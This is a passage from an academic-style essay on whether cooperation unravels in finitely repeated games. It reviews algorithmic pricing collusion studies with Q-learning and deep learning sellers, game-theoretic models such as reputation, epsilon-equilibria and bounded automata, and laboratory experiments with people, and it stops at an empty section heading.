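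For example, suppose that costs are zero, customers will pay up to 1, and they all buy from the cheaper seller. The second seller charges 0.45 in a random half of the periods and 1 in the rest. The first seller could always undercut and earn just under 0.45, but it learns to charge just under 1, which earns it just under 0.50 because it sells half the time. Customers pay about 0.72 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. The second seller earns about 0.22, much more than it would in a price war, and a finer mixture of prices would earn it more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give numerical evidence that prices reach at least about 74 percent of the monopoly level. For a stricter class of no-regret algorithms, they also show that a pair of such policies can be a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

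This seriously challenges the view that high prices require either threats or mistakes, but it doesn't help the case against unraveling, because the same thing can't happen in a prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other player does. A no-regret algorithm would fall another point behind the best fixed choice each time it cooperated, so it must end up defecting almost always. In a market with many prices, by contrast, a high price can be the best reply to a rival's average behavior.

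### Strategies in the two-price market

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel criticize the 2020 experiment itself. In their two-price version, a program that remembers one period has 16 possible strategies, so they could check all 256 pairs. Only three strategies are equilibria when both sellers use them: always charging the competitive price, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift. The last two punish undercutting, so they count as collusive.

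Neither collusive strategy is an equilibrium at the start, when a rival's prices are mostly random. A high price today then has little effect on what the rival charges tomorrow, so the competitive price is best in every situation. In the main simulation of den Boer and colleagues, grim trigger became an equilibrium only after 6,633 periods, when the programs still chose at random just over half the time. Win-stay, lose-shift did so after 12,308 periods, when random choices had fallen to 29 percent.

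By then most programs had learned always to charge the competitive price. To stop doing so, both programs had to try the high price by chance in the same period. The probability of this was 2 percent after 12,308 periods and less than 0.01 percent after 40,000. One coincidence was usually not enough, because a program that charged the high price alone earned only 0.118 and lowered its estimate of that price again. Both programs had to learn at nearly the same time that charging the high price together was profitable, before their experiments became too rare.

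Of 1,000 simulations, 41 percent ended with both sellers playing win-stay, lose-shift. Another 2.4 percent ended in grim trigger and 3.6 percent in permanent competition. The remaining 53 percent or so ended in strategies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so much of the high pricing didn't come from collusive equilibria. Some of the 53 percent may still have been stable in practice, because this strict test requires best replies in all four situations, including any that the sellers no longer reach. Calvano and colleagues checked only situations that still occurred when they found that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium.

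Den Boer and colleagues also construct a case in which the result of a forced price cut is misleading. Sellers A and B both charge the high price except in the period after A undercuts B, when both charge the low price. If an experimenter makes A cut its price once, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses overall at any discount factor above 0.27, so it looks as if B has punished A and then forgiven it. But A never reacts when B undercuts, so B could undercut in every period without being punished.

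The example proves that a price war after a forced cut does not by itself establish an equilibrium. But it describes the 2020 programs poorly, because B gives up about 8 percent of its possible profit by charging the high price, while the 2020 programs earned on average only 0.2 percent less than the best reply would have. The best-reply calculation and the forced cut are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. Den Boer and colleagues accept that a substantial part of the high prices in the 15-price market may be truly collusive, but they deny that anyone has demonstrated it.

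### Profits that arrive too late

Den Boer and colleagues calculate that in the 15-price market, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 adds less than 0.1 percent to the total value of its profits with everything it earns after period 165. But the programs needed at least 400,000 periods to settle. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective.

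On average, a program picks its price at random in more than 164 of the first 165 periods. In the 2020 market, random pricing happened to earn about a quarter more than competitive pricing would have, because most of the 15 prices lay between the competitive and the monopoly price. When den Boer and colleagues centered the list of prices on the competitive price, random pricing earned 22 percent less than competitive pricing.

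The obvious remedies both reduced collusion. When the programs in the two-price market phased out experimentation ten times as fast, the share of simulations that ended in collusive equilibria fell from 46 to 16 percent. The other remedy is to make the sellers more patient, so that they care about later periods. A discount factor of 0.999975 would make the first 400,000 periods count, but the share of collusive equilibria in the same market fell toward zero as the discount factor approached 1.

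Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs begin to raise prices long before they settle, and that firms could train the programs in simulations before using them. Den Boer and colleagues object that a program can't learn from a simulation what real customers will pay. Faster algorithms help, and Frick's neural networks could settle in 50,000 periods, but that is still about 300 times too long for a seller with a discount factor of 0.95.

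The timescale objection is close to decisive for a firm deciding whether to use this software. It matters less to whether learned cooperation can be stable, since a strategy can deter cheating no matter how long a program took to learn it. But players who will meet only a few hundred times would still be choosing at random at their last meeting.

### The same program on both sides

The sellers in the 2020 study start the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings, list of prices and initial estimates. Calculating those estimates requires knowing the profit from every combination of prices, which the sellers supposedly don't know. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that so much synchronization suggests the sellers would need an explicit cartel agreement.

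Some high prices depend entirely on this kind of symmetry. Two identical copies of an algorithm that makes no random choices try the same prices at the same time, so neither observes what undercutting would earn. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested a range of simple learning algorithms and found lasting high prices only when all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly fell to the competitive level.

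Two firms choosing independently would also have reason to avoid Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues matched it against Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses prices with a probability that grows with the profit they have brought in the past. The table gives a seller's discounted profit from the first period on, with 0 for the competitive profit and 1 for the monopoly profit, at a discount factor of 0.9999:

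| | The other uses Q-learning | The other uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A seller uses Q-learning** | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| **A seller uses Exp3** | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Choosing an algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm the other seller uses, but both earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3. An experiment that assigns Q-learning to both sellers therefore makes the cooperative choice for them before pricing begins. The dilemma depends on the sellers' patience, because at a discount factor of 0.95 neither algorithm has time to learn and the choice hardly matters.

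Den Boer and colleagues expect similar results even if the firms are less symmetric and each chooses its own learning rate and rate of experimenting, within reason, though they are less sure about different starting times. They also believe that programmers can build algorithms that collude with willing partners and compete against others. Such an algorithm would have to distinguish an invitation to cooperate from poor pricing when a rival sets a high price, which ordinary Q-learning isn't designed to do.

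### Why the cause of a high price matters

Some economists think this distinction doesn't matter. Bichler and colleagues quote an argument by Abada and coauthors that high prices harm consumers, whatever strategy or learning process produced them. On this view, lasting high prices set by algorithms that nobody designed to collude count as algorithmic collusion, even without punishment. That is a reasonable position for a competition authority, since customers pay the same either way.

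It is much less persuasive as a defense of the case against unraveling. Unraveling concerns players who know that they could gain by defecting. A seller that underestimates what undercutting earns doesn't know this, so its high price is little evidence of what it would do if it did know. Giving the seller better information would test this. If its restraint is real, it should keep its price high after learning what undercutting earns. Spontaneous coupling fails this test because it disappears with enough experimenting, and high prices that depend on inflated starting estimates fail it too.

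The patient, randomly experimenting programs of Calvano and colleagues did considerably better. They had tried undercutting many times, and in most cases their final strategies left them little to gain from it. But they had little to gain because undercutting lowered their profits in later periods, and in a last period there would be no later profits to lose.

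## The case that reasoning players can cooperate too

Learning programs may not be needed as a counterexample to unraveling. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have found several ways that players who reason carefully and know exactly which round is last can still cooperate for most of a game. They accept the theorem but relax one of its assumptions at a time, often only slightly, which changes the prediction from defection in every round to defection in the last few. On this view, unraveling requires conditions so strict that real players, however intelligent, seldom meet them.

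This is only reassuring if the cooperation survives when players reason better or the end of the game gets closer. It survives much better in some of the results than in others.

### A small chance that the rival reciprocates

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other will defect at the end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) instead assumes that players have a small doubt about this.

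It is easiest to see why doubt helps when only one player is reasoning. Suppose that *n* rounds remain and that the rival follows grim trigger with probability *q* and otherwise always defects. The player can defect from now on. Or the player can cooperate until the last round and defect only then, giving up earlier if the rival defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the totals are:

| | The rival follows grim trigger | The rival always defects |
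|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the last round** | 2*n* + 1 | *n* − 1 |
| **Defect from now on** | *n* + 2 | *n* |

Cooperating gains *n* − 1 points against grim trigger and loses 1 point against a rival who always defects. It is at least as good as defecting when *q*(*n* − 1) ≥ 1 − *q*, which simplifies to

*q* ≥ 1/*n*.

With a hundred rounds left, a 1 percent chance that the rival reciprocates is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. The chance must be at least 10 percent with ten rounds left and 50 percent with two. The threshold also depends on the payoff from cooperating alone. If a lone cooperator lost 9 points instead of getting 0, the player would need a chance of about 53 percent with ten rounds left.

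In the full model, the rival has a small probability of being a tit-for-tat player and is otherwise as rational and selfish as the first player. Even a rational rival has a reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat never answers cooperation with defection, so a rival who defects after the first player cooperates reveals that they are rational, and both players then defect until the end. A rational rival who imitates tit-for-tat leaves the first player unsure which kind they face. The first player can therefore expect both kinds of rival to cooperate for most of the game, which makes cooperating much more attractive than in the simple case.

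The proof compares what a rational rival gains and loses by dropping the imitation. Count payoffs relative to mutual defection, so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 point a round and defecting alone is worth 2. A rival who defects gets at most 2 points now and nothing afterward. A rival who cooperates may lose 1 point now. But the first player can always cooperate until betrayed, which earns a point a round if the rival really is a tit-for-tat player and costs little otherwise, and a rival who imitates tit-for-tat earns nearly as much as the first player does. From this, Kreps and colleagues derive that the rival can expect at least *q*(*n* − 2) − 5 points from the later rounds. Cooperating is therefore better when *q*(*n* − 2) − 6 > 2, or

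*n* > 8/*q* + 2.

If *q* is 10 percent, a rational rival is sure to return cooperation while more than 82 rounds remain. If the players also settle on an equilibrium where neither could do better in another equilibrium without the other doing worse, both cooperate in more than 900 rounds of a thousand-round game. The upper limit on the number of rounds with any defection depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so there may be much less defection than the formula allows. But with the same 10 percent doubt, the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game of ten or even eighty rounds.

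The doubt can also be very indirect. Suppose the rival is rational and the first player knows it, but the rival isn't sure that the first player knows. The rival then imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive the first player, who pretends to be deceived because this brings a higher payoff. Kreps and colleagues show that the doubt can be several steps further removed, as long as the rival's rationality isn't common knowledge.

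But the effect depends on the kind of doubt. Doubt about whether a player will play tit-for-tat makes cooperation hard to avoid, while other kinds generally only make it possible. If each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation, one equilibrium has cooperation until the last few rounds, but others do not. If only one player's tastes are in doubt, both defect throughout. Benoît and Krishna prove that almost any outcome of a long game can be an equilibrium when there is a small chance that each player doesn't care about the payoffs at all.

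Kreps and colleagues assume that some players may reciprocate but don't explain why they would. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* derives this uncertainty about players from an evolutionary model. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' 1982 model on people and found that it predicted their behavior well.

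Better reasoning alone does not weaken this kind of cooperation, because the players in the model already reason perfectly. Better information might weaken it. If rivals could inspect each other and publicly confirm that neither would ever reciprocate, the doubt would disappear and the game would unravel. A shorter horizon also weakens cooperation, because a player has to trust the rival more when less time remains.

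### Aumann and Binmore on unexpected moves

In the 1982 model the doubt exists before play begins. Binmore's objection to backward induction suggests that it could also arise during play, between players who started out with common knowledge that both were rational. Aumann rejects this. Much of their dispute concerns the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. A version with four moves has these payoffs:

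| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

Bob would stop at move 4 because he prefers 6 to 5. Foreseeing this, Ann would stop at move 3, so Bob would stop at move 2, and Ann therefore stops at move 1. Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although they could have had 6 and 5.

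Aumann's 1995 theorem reaches this outcome by assuming common knowledge that each player would choose rationally at every move, including moves that the game will never reach. Binmore, in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, objects that Ann's reason for stopping is her belief about what Bob would do if she continued, but her continuing would give Bob reason to doubt that she is rational. If Ann thinks there is more than a one-third chance that Bob would then continue too, she does better by continuing, since she can stop at move 3 and collect 4. Aumann insists that his theorem has no implications for what players would do after an unexpected move. Binmore replies that the theorem then can't establish that stopping is rational either.

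Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls this kind of objection unsound and also gives a proof that avoids it. The proof assumes only common knowledge that the players choose rationally at moves the game actually reaches. Suppose the game could get past the first move, and the last move it could reach is move 3. At move 2, Bob knows that Ann will stop at move 3 and leave him with 3, so he should stop and take 4. But then the game would not reach move 3. The same contradiction arises for any later move, so the game must end at the first one. Aumann acknowledges that this weaker assumption isn't enough in some games where players take turns.

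Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, compares Aumann's theorem with an opposite result by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Both are correct, but they rely on different meanings of "if Ann continued". Roughly, an unexpected move can change what the players expect of each other later in Stalnaker's sense, but not in Aumann's. Binmore (1997), in *Rationality and backward induction*, argues that such questions depend on context that the formal models leave out. That seems right for real players, who can't tell from the payoffs alone whether an unexpected offer to cooperate is a mistake or a signal.

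Even if Aumann is right, his theorem is a weak basis for forecasts. His 1998 proof requires common knowledge that is absolutely certain, and he warns that believing something with probability 1 is not enough. Reasoning better doesn't give a player this kind of certainty about another player.

### Settling for almost the best payoff

Players might also cooperate because defecting would gain them so little. Over 100 rounds, two players who follow grim trigger cooperate throughout and earn 200 points each. Either could earn at most 201 by deviating, and only by waiting until the last round to defect. If neither changes plans for an extra half a percent, neither defects in the last round, and the backward induction can't start.

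*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980) applies this idea to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. An epsilon-equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing their own plan. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, such an equilibrium can sustain a cartel for any given length of time. If there are many firms and little time, every such equilibrium is close to competition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the last point is also harder to ignore in a shorter game, because it is worth 5 percent of the total over ten rounds and 25 percent over two.

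Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out a weakness in this account. Radner's approach lets players judge a deviation as of the start of the game, when a distant gain looks small. With a discount factor of 0.95, an extra point in round 101 is worth only about 0.006 points in round one. But a player who reaches that round can still choose between 2 points and 3. They show that if players judge each choice when they make it, always defecting is the only epsilon-equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma for any epsilon below 1 point. The problem is serious because players in the last round have no reason to care how their choice looked a hundred rounds earlier.

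Radner's idea works better when players can cooperate by degrees. In *Cooperation for pennies*, Conlon (1996) proves that in such games a very small epsilon can support full cooperation until very near the end, and that epsilon's exact size hardly matters.

For example, suppose that each player chooses an effort between 0 and 1, gets twice the other's effort and pays the square of their own. In a single round the best choice is 0, although full effort by both would earn each of them 1 point. Now suppose that neither player bothers to deviate for a gain of 0.01 points or less. In the last round, both can choose an effort of 0.10, because dropping to 0 would gain only 0.01. Each then earns 0.19, which they can threaten to withhold if somebody cheats in the round before. That allows an effort of 0.45 in that round, because cheating would gain 0.20 but lose 0.19. The threat keeps growing as one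 works backward:

| Round | Effort if players ignore gains up to 0.01 | Effort if they ignore gains up to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third to last | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Second to last | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Last | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Making the players a hundred times more exacting lowers their effort in the last three rounds and leaves the earlier rounds unchanged. This result also answers the objection about timing, because the players do not discount later gains and they judge each gain when they could take it. But it does not apply if the last decision is all or nothing.

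Whether players who reason better will still cooperate in this way depends on what they want. A person can notice that defecting would earn an extra point and still choose not to, but an agent designed to maximize its payoff will defect.

### Players with limited memory

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) keeps the players strictly self-interested but limits the complexity of their strategies. It treats each player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the rival's move determines which state comes next.

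Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. To cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, a machine has to count to ten, which takes ten states. If both players are limited to nine states, neither can do this. A player facing tit-for-tat could still start defecting in round nine, but that would earn 3 points in that round and 1 in the next, the same total as cooperating in both. Tit-for-tat is therefore a best reply to itself, and both players can cooperate in all ten rounds.

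Neyman's theorem also covers machines with far more states than they need to count the rounds. In a long enough game, there is an equilibrium arbitrarily close to full cooperation even if the number of states is, say, the tenth power of the number of rounds. Roughly, the players follow such a complicated pattern of moves that they have no states left for counting. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves a more general result, in which only one of the two players needs to be limited in this way.

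Players with enough memory go back to defecting. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that once the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate, the limit on memory makes no difference and only the equilibria of the unrestricted game remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means the players defect in every round.

An exponential number of states takes very little memory, because each added bit doubles the number of states. One bit per round is enough to record every move the rival makes, and therefore to carry out any strategy. For a thousand rounds, that is 125 bytes. Even a very basic computer has more memory than that, so Neyman's result gives little reason to expect cooperation from modern AI systems in games of ordinary length.

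Players with enough memory might still not think about the end. The economist Ariel Rubinstein has argued that people generally treat even short games with a known end as if they were open-ended. Benoît and Krishna find it odd to assume that otherwise rational players would see twenty rounds as infinitely many. The assumption would be odder still for an agent that can read the number of rounds in a description of the game.

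Better reasoning can also help cooperation when there is no known end. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents in infinitely repeated games. Agents that only predict the rival's next move and respond to it end up close to an equilibrium of the game played once, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Agents that compare whole plans can sustain cooperation because they consider the later losses from defecting. If the game had a known end, these agents would find by the same comparison that defecting in the last round brings no later losses.

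### Something left to lose in the last round

Players with perfect reasoning, complete information and unlimited memory can still cooperate if the game gives them something to lose at the end. Benoît and Krishna (1985) prove this in *Finitely Repeated Games* for games in which a single round has several equilibria. In their later synthesis, they explain that doubts about the rival and indifference to small gains can sustain cooperation in the same way, by making it possible to threaten players near the end.

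The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, but adding an option can change that. Suppose each player can also retaliate, for example by imposing an embargo. If both retaliate, each gets −1, and if only one does, both get −2. Mutual retaliation is then an equilibrium, because a player who stopped alone would do worse. Mutual defection, which gives each player 1, is still an equilibrium. The players can plan to cooperate until the last round, then defect if nobody has cheated and retaliate if somebody has. Cheating gains 1 point but loses at least 2, so even a two-round game can have cooperation in its first round.

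The general theorem requires each player to have at least two equilibria with different payoffs for that player. In a long enough game, the players' average payoffs can then come close to those of almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) refines this condition so that only one player needs two such equilibria at first. The others can use the difference in payoffs to make that player help or hurt a second player in an earlier round. This gives the second player something to lose, and the process repeats until the threats cover everyone.

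Better reasoning doesn't weaken these threats, since each player wants to carry out the punishment if the others do. A shorter horizon matters only if it leaves too little time to punish. If cheating gained 5 points instead of 1, the players in the example would need three rounds at the end to make the threat large enough, because retaliation lowers a cheater's score by only 2 points per round compared with mutual defection.

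The more serious difficulty is that players may forgive each other. After one player cheats, both would rather defect in the last round and get 1 than retaliate and get −1. If they can talk, they may agree to drop the punishment, and a player who expects this is not deterred from cheating. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, study which equilibria are immune to such agreements. As the game gets longer, the average payoffs in these equilibria approach either a single outcome or a connected range of outcomes, none of which can be improved for one player without hurting another. In the example with retaliation, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

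A threat is more robust if punishing the cheater benefits the other player. Suppose that after the last round Ann and Bob must agree on one of two standards. One gives Ann 5 points and Bob 1, the other does the reverse, and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. They plan to choose by coin toss if both have cooperated, which gives each an average of 3 points, and to use Bob's standard if Ann has cheated. Cheating would gain Ann 1 point but lose her 2 in the choice of standard, and Bob would have no reason to let her off.

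## Learners and people facing a known last round

An airline seat is worthless once the plane has left, so two airlines selling tickets for the same route and day both know when their market will end. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) put learning programs in such a market. The experiment tests unraveling much more directly than the endless markets do, because the programs could observe how much time was left.

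### Twenty periods before departure

Two identical sellers set their prices at the same time in each of the 20 periods of an episode. The market then closes and a new episode begins. Each seller has 8,800 seats to sell per episode, an average of 440 per period. In every period, each seller's program observes the last prices, both sellers' remaining seats and the time, then chooses one of 15 prices, aiming to earn as much as possible over the episode.

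Theory predicts competition in every period. A single period has only one equilibrium, in which both sellers charge the competitive price, so backward induction applies as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. The limited number of seats makes the competitive price harder to calculate, because a seat sold today is not available tomorrow. To find it, Friedrich and colleagues let each simulated seller fix all 20 prices in advance and searched numerically for two price lists that were best replies to each other. With a cost of 1 per seat, the competitive price was 1.69 in every period, and the joint monopoly price was 1.93.

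The researchers trained 100 pairs of learners with each of two methods, using 50,000 episodes for deep Q-networks (DQN) and 1,000 for proximal policy optimization (PPO). DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. PPO directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price, in small steps.

The PPO and DQN programs both learned to compete at first, while their rivals' prices were still mostly random. As random choices became rarer, the two sellers raised their prices together. Friedrich and colleagues measured this with a collusion index, which works like the profit gain but is lower when one seller benefits more than the other. Over the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN.

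These figures are well below the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found in their endless market, but the difference is hard to interpret. With so few seats to sell, even competing sellers charge high prices, so they would earn only about 11 percent more at the monopoly price. Without the limit on seats, they would earn about 50 percent more. An index of 0.43 therefore means the PPO sellers earned roughly 5 percent more than they would have by competing.

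### How prices move before the deadline

The trained DQN sellers start an episode with fairly low prices and raise them gradually, but both undercut near the end. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs can learn that nobody will punish a late price cut, although the programs don't extend this reasoning back to the first period.

Q-learning could in principle carry the unraveling back from the last period. Once a program has learned that profits in period 20 will be low whatever it does, it has no reason to keep its price high in period 19, and later it can learn the same about period 18. But each step depends on the program trying the right price cut often enough to learn that it raises profit. Friedrich and colleagues think a program experimenting at random is unlikely to discover the whole chain. The gains are also small. With their demand formula, undercutting the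 monopoly price once without punishment adds only about 1 percent to a seller's profit for the episode.

The PPO sellers, by contrast, start with high prices and slowly undercut each other, but their prices are still collusive when the episode ends. A seller that doesn't undercut in the last period gives up profit and gets nothing in return, so the PPO sellers have apparently failed to learn something profitable. The DQN sellers are better evidence about unraveling, despite their lower index, because they have learned part of what the end implies and still keep prices up before it.

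Longer episodes led to more collusion with both methods. This fits the claim that cooperation falls as the horizon gets shorter, a claim the backward-induction theorem doesn't imply.

When the researchers also hid the clock from the programs, the index fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. It should have risen if a visible end had been holding collusion back. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the programs could still see how many seats were left, which is a good indication of the time.

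### Weak punishment, spare seats and a familiar rival

To find out what sustained the high prices, Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN seller to undercut in period 1 or period 9. Its rival reacted only slightly, and both soon returned to their usual prices. The seller that had undercut broke even over the episode and its rival lost 0.2 percent, so the DQN sellers had no reason to undercut in the middle of an episode and little reason to avoid it. In the endless market, by contrast, a forced price cut typically cost the undercutter 3 or 4 percent.

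Friedrich and colleagues also trained DQN sellers without a seat limit, and the results largely rule out spare seats as an alternative explanation for the late price cuts. With the limit, each seller sells only 365 seats a period at the monopoly price, so it would have 1,500 left after 20 periods. It might then cut its price before departure just to fill them, whether or not anyone could punish it. But the sellers without a limit charged high prices from the first period, responded more strongly to a forced price cut, and still undercut near the end.

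The most serious weakness is that the same two programs train together throughout, so each departure is followed by another flight against the same competitor. They set prices without any record of earlier episodes, but a price cut in one episode affects what the rival learns and therefore how it prices later. Although each program tries to maximize its profit only in the current episode, the two have thousands of episodes in which to adapt to each other. Friedrich and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which new opponents disrupted collusion, much as new partners did in the endless market.

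Collusion also depends on whether each program can tell what its rival is doing. When the researchers trained PPO sellers on many parallel episodes, which made the rival's behavior look noisier, the sellers learned to compete and never stopped.

### People learn to cooperate before they learn to stop

Laboratory experiments with people usually give each player a new partner after every game. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 students play 25 ten-round games against changing anonymous opponents. In each round, both players chose either a high or a low price. Each earned 60 pfennigs if both chose the high price and 10 if both chose the low price. If only one player chose the low price, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50.

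In the third game, only 4 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once somebody had defected, both defected until the end. By the thirteenth game, 16 of 18 did so. From then on, players planned to defect earlier and earlier, and the average round in which they intended to start fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25. The six groups' averages in the last game ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. Some of these numbers are estimates, because a player whose opponent defects first never reveals when he would have defected himself. Selten and Stoecker filled most of these gaps using the expectations and reasons they had asked participants to write down.

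If the average had kept falling at the same rate, it would have reached the first round after about 43 more games. Selten and Stoecker thought it might instead level off, and they built a learning model to explore the question. In the model, a player whose opponent defects first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defects in the same round as the opponent may do this too, usually with a lower probability. A player who defects first may plan to defect one round later, since the opponent might have gone on cooperating.

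The long-run result can depend on tiny differences in these probabilities. Suppose players start defecting one round earlier 10 percent of the time after both defected in the same round, and one round later 40 percent of the time after defecting first. If players whose opponents defected first move earlier 26.4 percent of the time, almost everybody in a large population eventually starts defecting in one of the last three rounds, but raising that figure to 26.5 percent leads almost everybody to start in one of the first three.

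In a small group, the model predicts that cooperation eventually disappears, because the latest round in which anyone plans to defect can move earlier but never later. Selten and Stoecker warn that this could take very long, and that a few exceptions to the model's rules might prevent it. The model didn't describe everyone in the experiment well. Three of the 35 participants never intended to defect in the second half, as a matter of principle.

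### Payoffs and the speed of unraveling

Other experiments seemed to contradict Selten and Stoecker. Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later as players gained experience. Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants, and found two kinds of learning that shift the average first defection in opposite directions. Beginners often defect early and switch back and forth. With practice, most people come to use threshold strategies, cooperating until a round they have chosen in advance, or until the other player defects, and then defecting for good. As they learn this, the early defections disappear and the average first defection comes later. But players also learn to choose earlier rounds, as each tries to defect just before the other. An average over all games can therefore hide unraveling for a long time.

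Their own experiment combined two game lengths with two payoff tables. In both tables, mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points and mutual defection earned each 39. In the easy version, a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator got 22. In the difficult version they got 87 and 5, so players had more to gain by defecting on a cooperator and more to lose by cooperating alone. Participants played 20 or 30 games with changing partners.

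To compare the four games, Embrey and colleagues calculated how likely a player must think it is that the other follows grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be worth choosing. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting alone, *ℓ* the loss from cooperating alone, and *H* the number of rounds. Against grim trigger, a player earns *H* by also following it and 1 + *g* by always defecting. Against a player who always defects, the same choices earn −*ℓ* and 0. The two strategies do equally well when the probability of grim trigger is

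*ℓ*/(*H* − 1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, *g* and *ℓ* are both 1, and the required probability is 1/(*H* − 1), or 11 percent over ten rounds. The table shows the required probability for the four games in the experiment, along with the share of players who cooperated in the first round:

| Game | Required probability | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
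|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% |

In the later games, the cooperation rate in the last round was only 3 or 4 percent, whatever the payoffs and length. Almost everybody still cooperated at the start of the easy eight-round game. When cooperation in that game lasted past the first round, the most common round for it to break down moved earlier by about one round for every ten games played.

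Thirty games were too few to show the long-run outcome, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. First-round cooperation stayed above 80 percent in the easy eight-round game but soon fell below 10 percent in the other three. The payoffs explained much more of this difference than the participants did. When the researchers gave simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. In the easy game, cooperation was still falling slowly after 1,000 games, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it would eventually settle above zero.

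### Four hundred games

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had people play for much longer. They recruited participants online, and 94 finished an experiment of up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, changing partners after every game. The payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1 are equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

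For about a week, the first defection came earlier from day to day, as in the shorter experiments. After that, the changes were too small to detect. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout, and in 15 to 20 percent of games neither player defected.

The explanation seems to be a minority who refused to defect first. From the seventh day on, 36 of the 94 participants followed grim trigger in at least 80 percent of their games, although they earned less than the others on every day after the first. Their presence gave the other players a reason to wait. Suppose 40 percent of players follow grim trigger and everybody else defects from round seven. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who defects from round six earns 17 points against either kind of partner. A player who waits until round ten earns 21 points against grim trigger and 15 against the others, or 17.4 on average,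 so waiting is better than defecting from round six. If only 5 percent of players followed grim trigger, waiting would earn 15.3 points on average and the unraveling would continue.

Mao and colleagues found the same in simulations. When none of the simulated players refused to defect first, they were defecting from round one within 400 games. When 40 percent refused, cooperation lasted for at least 4,000 games. The share needed to stop the unraveling was about 10 percent.

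These simulations assume that resilient cooperators never change their minds, so they can't establish that cooperation would last forever among real people. Some participants gave up. One wrote that they started out cooperative but, after being cheated repeatedly, began defecting in the last round, then in the ninth, and finally in the eighth. The daily breaks may also have helped sustain cooperation, because cooperation in the last two rounds rose by about 14 to 17 percentage points overnight. Players could also guess that they would meet the same people again, although they couldn't recognize them.

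The payoffs were also favorable. The required probability was only 11 percent, even lower than in the easy eight-round game of Embrey and colleagues. The experiment is good evidence that unraveling can stop in such a game, but a difficult game might unravel completely.

### Whether more training would finish the job

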